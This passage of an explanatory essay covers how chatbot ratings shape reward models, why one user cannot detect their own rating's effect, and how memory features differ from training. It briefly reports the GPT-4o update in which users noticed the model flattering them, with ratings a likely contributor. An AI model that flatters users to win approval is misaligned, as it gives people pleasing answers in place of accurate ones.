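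People who currently rate replies without thinking would gain most from an explanation of how ratings affect the model. Companies might worry that people who understand the effect will try to manipulate it, for instance by organising others to vote down every refusal. That is a real risk, but a determined group can already guess what ratings are for.

The notice is therefore adequate for privacy if it also covers the override and, at Google, the other chats, but it doesn't adequately explain what users' ratings could do to the model. Adding one sentence would fix most of that: "We may use ratings to make future versions more likely to give replies that people like." This would be true even if the company ignored a particular click, and it would make clear that ratings measure what people like rather than what is correct.

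A notice at a rating button cannot cover implicit signals like Chai's, because someone who keeps talking without rating anything will not see it. A company that uses such signals would have to explain them during sign-up or in the settings.

### Why one user can't trace an effect

Even a user who knew exactly how a company used ratings couldn't find out how their own click had affected the model. King and colleagues call it practically impossible to isolate the effect of any single piece of training data, and a rating is usually a very small piece.

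Imagine that a company has 10,000 ratings of replies that advise people to see a doctor before stopping a medication, and 6,000 of them are thumbs up. The approval rate is 60%. One more thumbs down changes it to

$$\frac{6{,}000}{10{,}001} = 59.994\%$$

while a thousand more would lower it to 54.5%. A reward model learns from patterns in the text instead of keeping a tally like this, but the proportions are still instructive. The thousand users together may have changed what the reward model prefers, and yet taking away any one of their clicks would have made almost no difference.

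Any effect also comes late. The company has to collect the ratings, train the reward model, use it to train a new chatbot and release it, and by then the user may have forgotten the original reply. The new version will differ in other ways too, because the company has probably added new data and adjusted other reward signals. A safety reward might even cancel out the ratings' influence, leaving the advice about medication unchanged.

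Users also see too few replies to detect modest changes. In Han and colleagues' experiment, the moderate weight on hearts raised the share of replies containing "bye" from 0.72% to 2.0%, which is easy to measure across a million prompts. If the goodbyes were spread evenly, someone who read 100 replies would have about a 51% chance of seeing at least one "bye" with the original version and an 87% chance with the new one. Seeing one is therefore very weak evidence of which version they have, even though "bye" appears in almost three times as many of the new version's replies.

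Large changes are easier to spot, particularly when many people get the same update and compare replies. Users noticed the flattery in the GPT-4o update before OpenAI identified ratings as a likely contributor. But they had no way to determine the cause, since a flattering reply looks the same whether it comes from thumbs ratings, other training data or the system prompt.

Users can't tell whether their clicks changed the model even by asking the same question before and after an update. Chatbots normally choose their words partly at random, so one model can give two different answers to the same question. A company may also be testing several versions at once, so two friends who compare replies may be talking to different models.

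Companies can learn much more than users about how feedback changes a model because they can compare models trained with and without it, as Meta did for all users' heart reactions combined. To measure the effect of one person's reaction, Meta would have to retrain the model without it and find a difference larger than the random variation between training runs. Nobody has a practical reason to do this for a single thumbs down.

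Users can't tell from a chatbot's behavior whether a company's account of how it uses ratings is true. To find out whether thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings influence Claude or Gemini, they have to rely on the company to disclose it, or on a regulator or researcher with access to the company's records.

### Memory features change replies for one person

Many users will nevertheless feel that a chatbot has learned from them, and they may well be right, because several chatbots have memory features. ChatGPT can recall details and preferences from a person's earlier chats and use them to tailor its replies. King and colleagues found that this feature was on by default in 2025, as was a similar Microsoft Copilot feature that remembered people's names, interests and goals. The user may ask the chatbot to remember something, or it may pick out details on its own.

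Memory doesn't require training. The company only has to store some information about the user and give it to the model with their next question. Earlier messages in the same chat have a similar effect because the model reads them before it writes the next reply.

| | Earlier messages in the chat | Memory | Training on ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose replies can change | The user's, in that chat | The user's, across chats | Those of everyone who uses the new model |
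| When | From the next reply | As soon as the next chat | When the company releases a newly trained model |
| What the user can do afterwards | Start a new chat | Turn memory off | Refuse future training, which leaves existing models unchanged |

Users can easily credit a rating for a change it didn't cause. Suppose a user writes "Just give me a straight answer about my medication", presses thumbs down, and finds ChatGPT blunter the next day. Memory may have stored the request, or the difference could be chance. A reward signal from the click would take much longer to reach a finished model. The user might still conclude that thumbs down adjusts their own chatbot, and start rating replies by personal taste without realising that the ratings may affect other people.

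If the blunter tone disappears when the user turns memory off, memory is the likely explanation. If it remains and friends notice it too, the company may have changed the model or its instructions, but that wouldn't show that ratings were the reason.

The opt-out from training and the switch for memory are also separate controls. For *Understanding Users’ Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026), researchers built a panel that showed participants both controls, to make them easier to find. If the user with the blood test opts out of training but leaves memory on, ChatGPT may mention the test in a new chat a week later, and the user could reasonably conclude that the opt-out had failed.

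Memory and training may also not be completely separate. Stored memories are text about a person, so a company could train on them as it does on conversations. King and colleagues consider this one of the main privacy questions about personalisation, and the policies they read in 2025 didn't make clear whether companies excluded memories from training.
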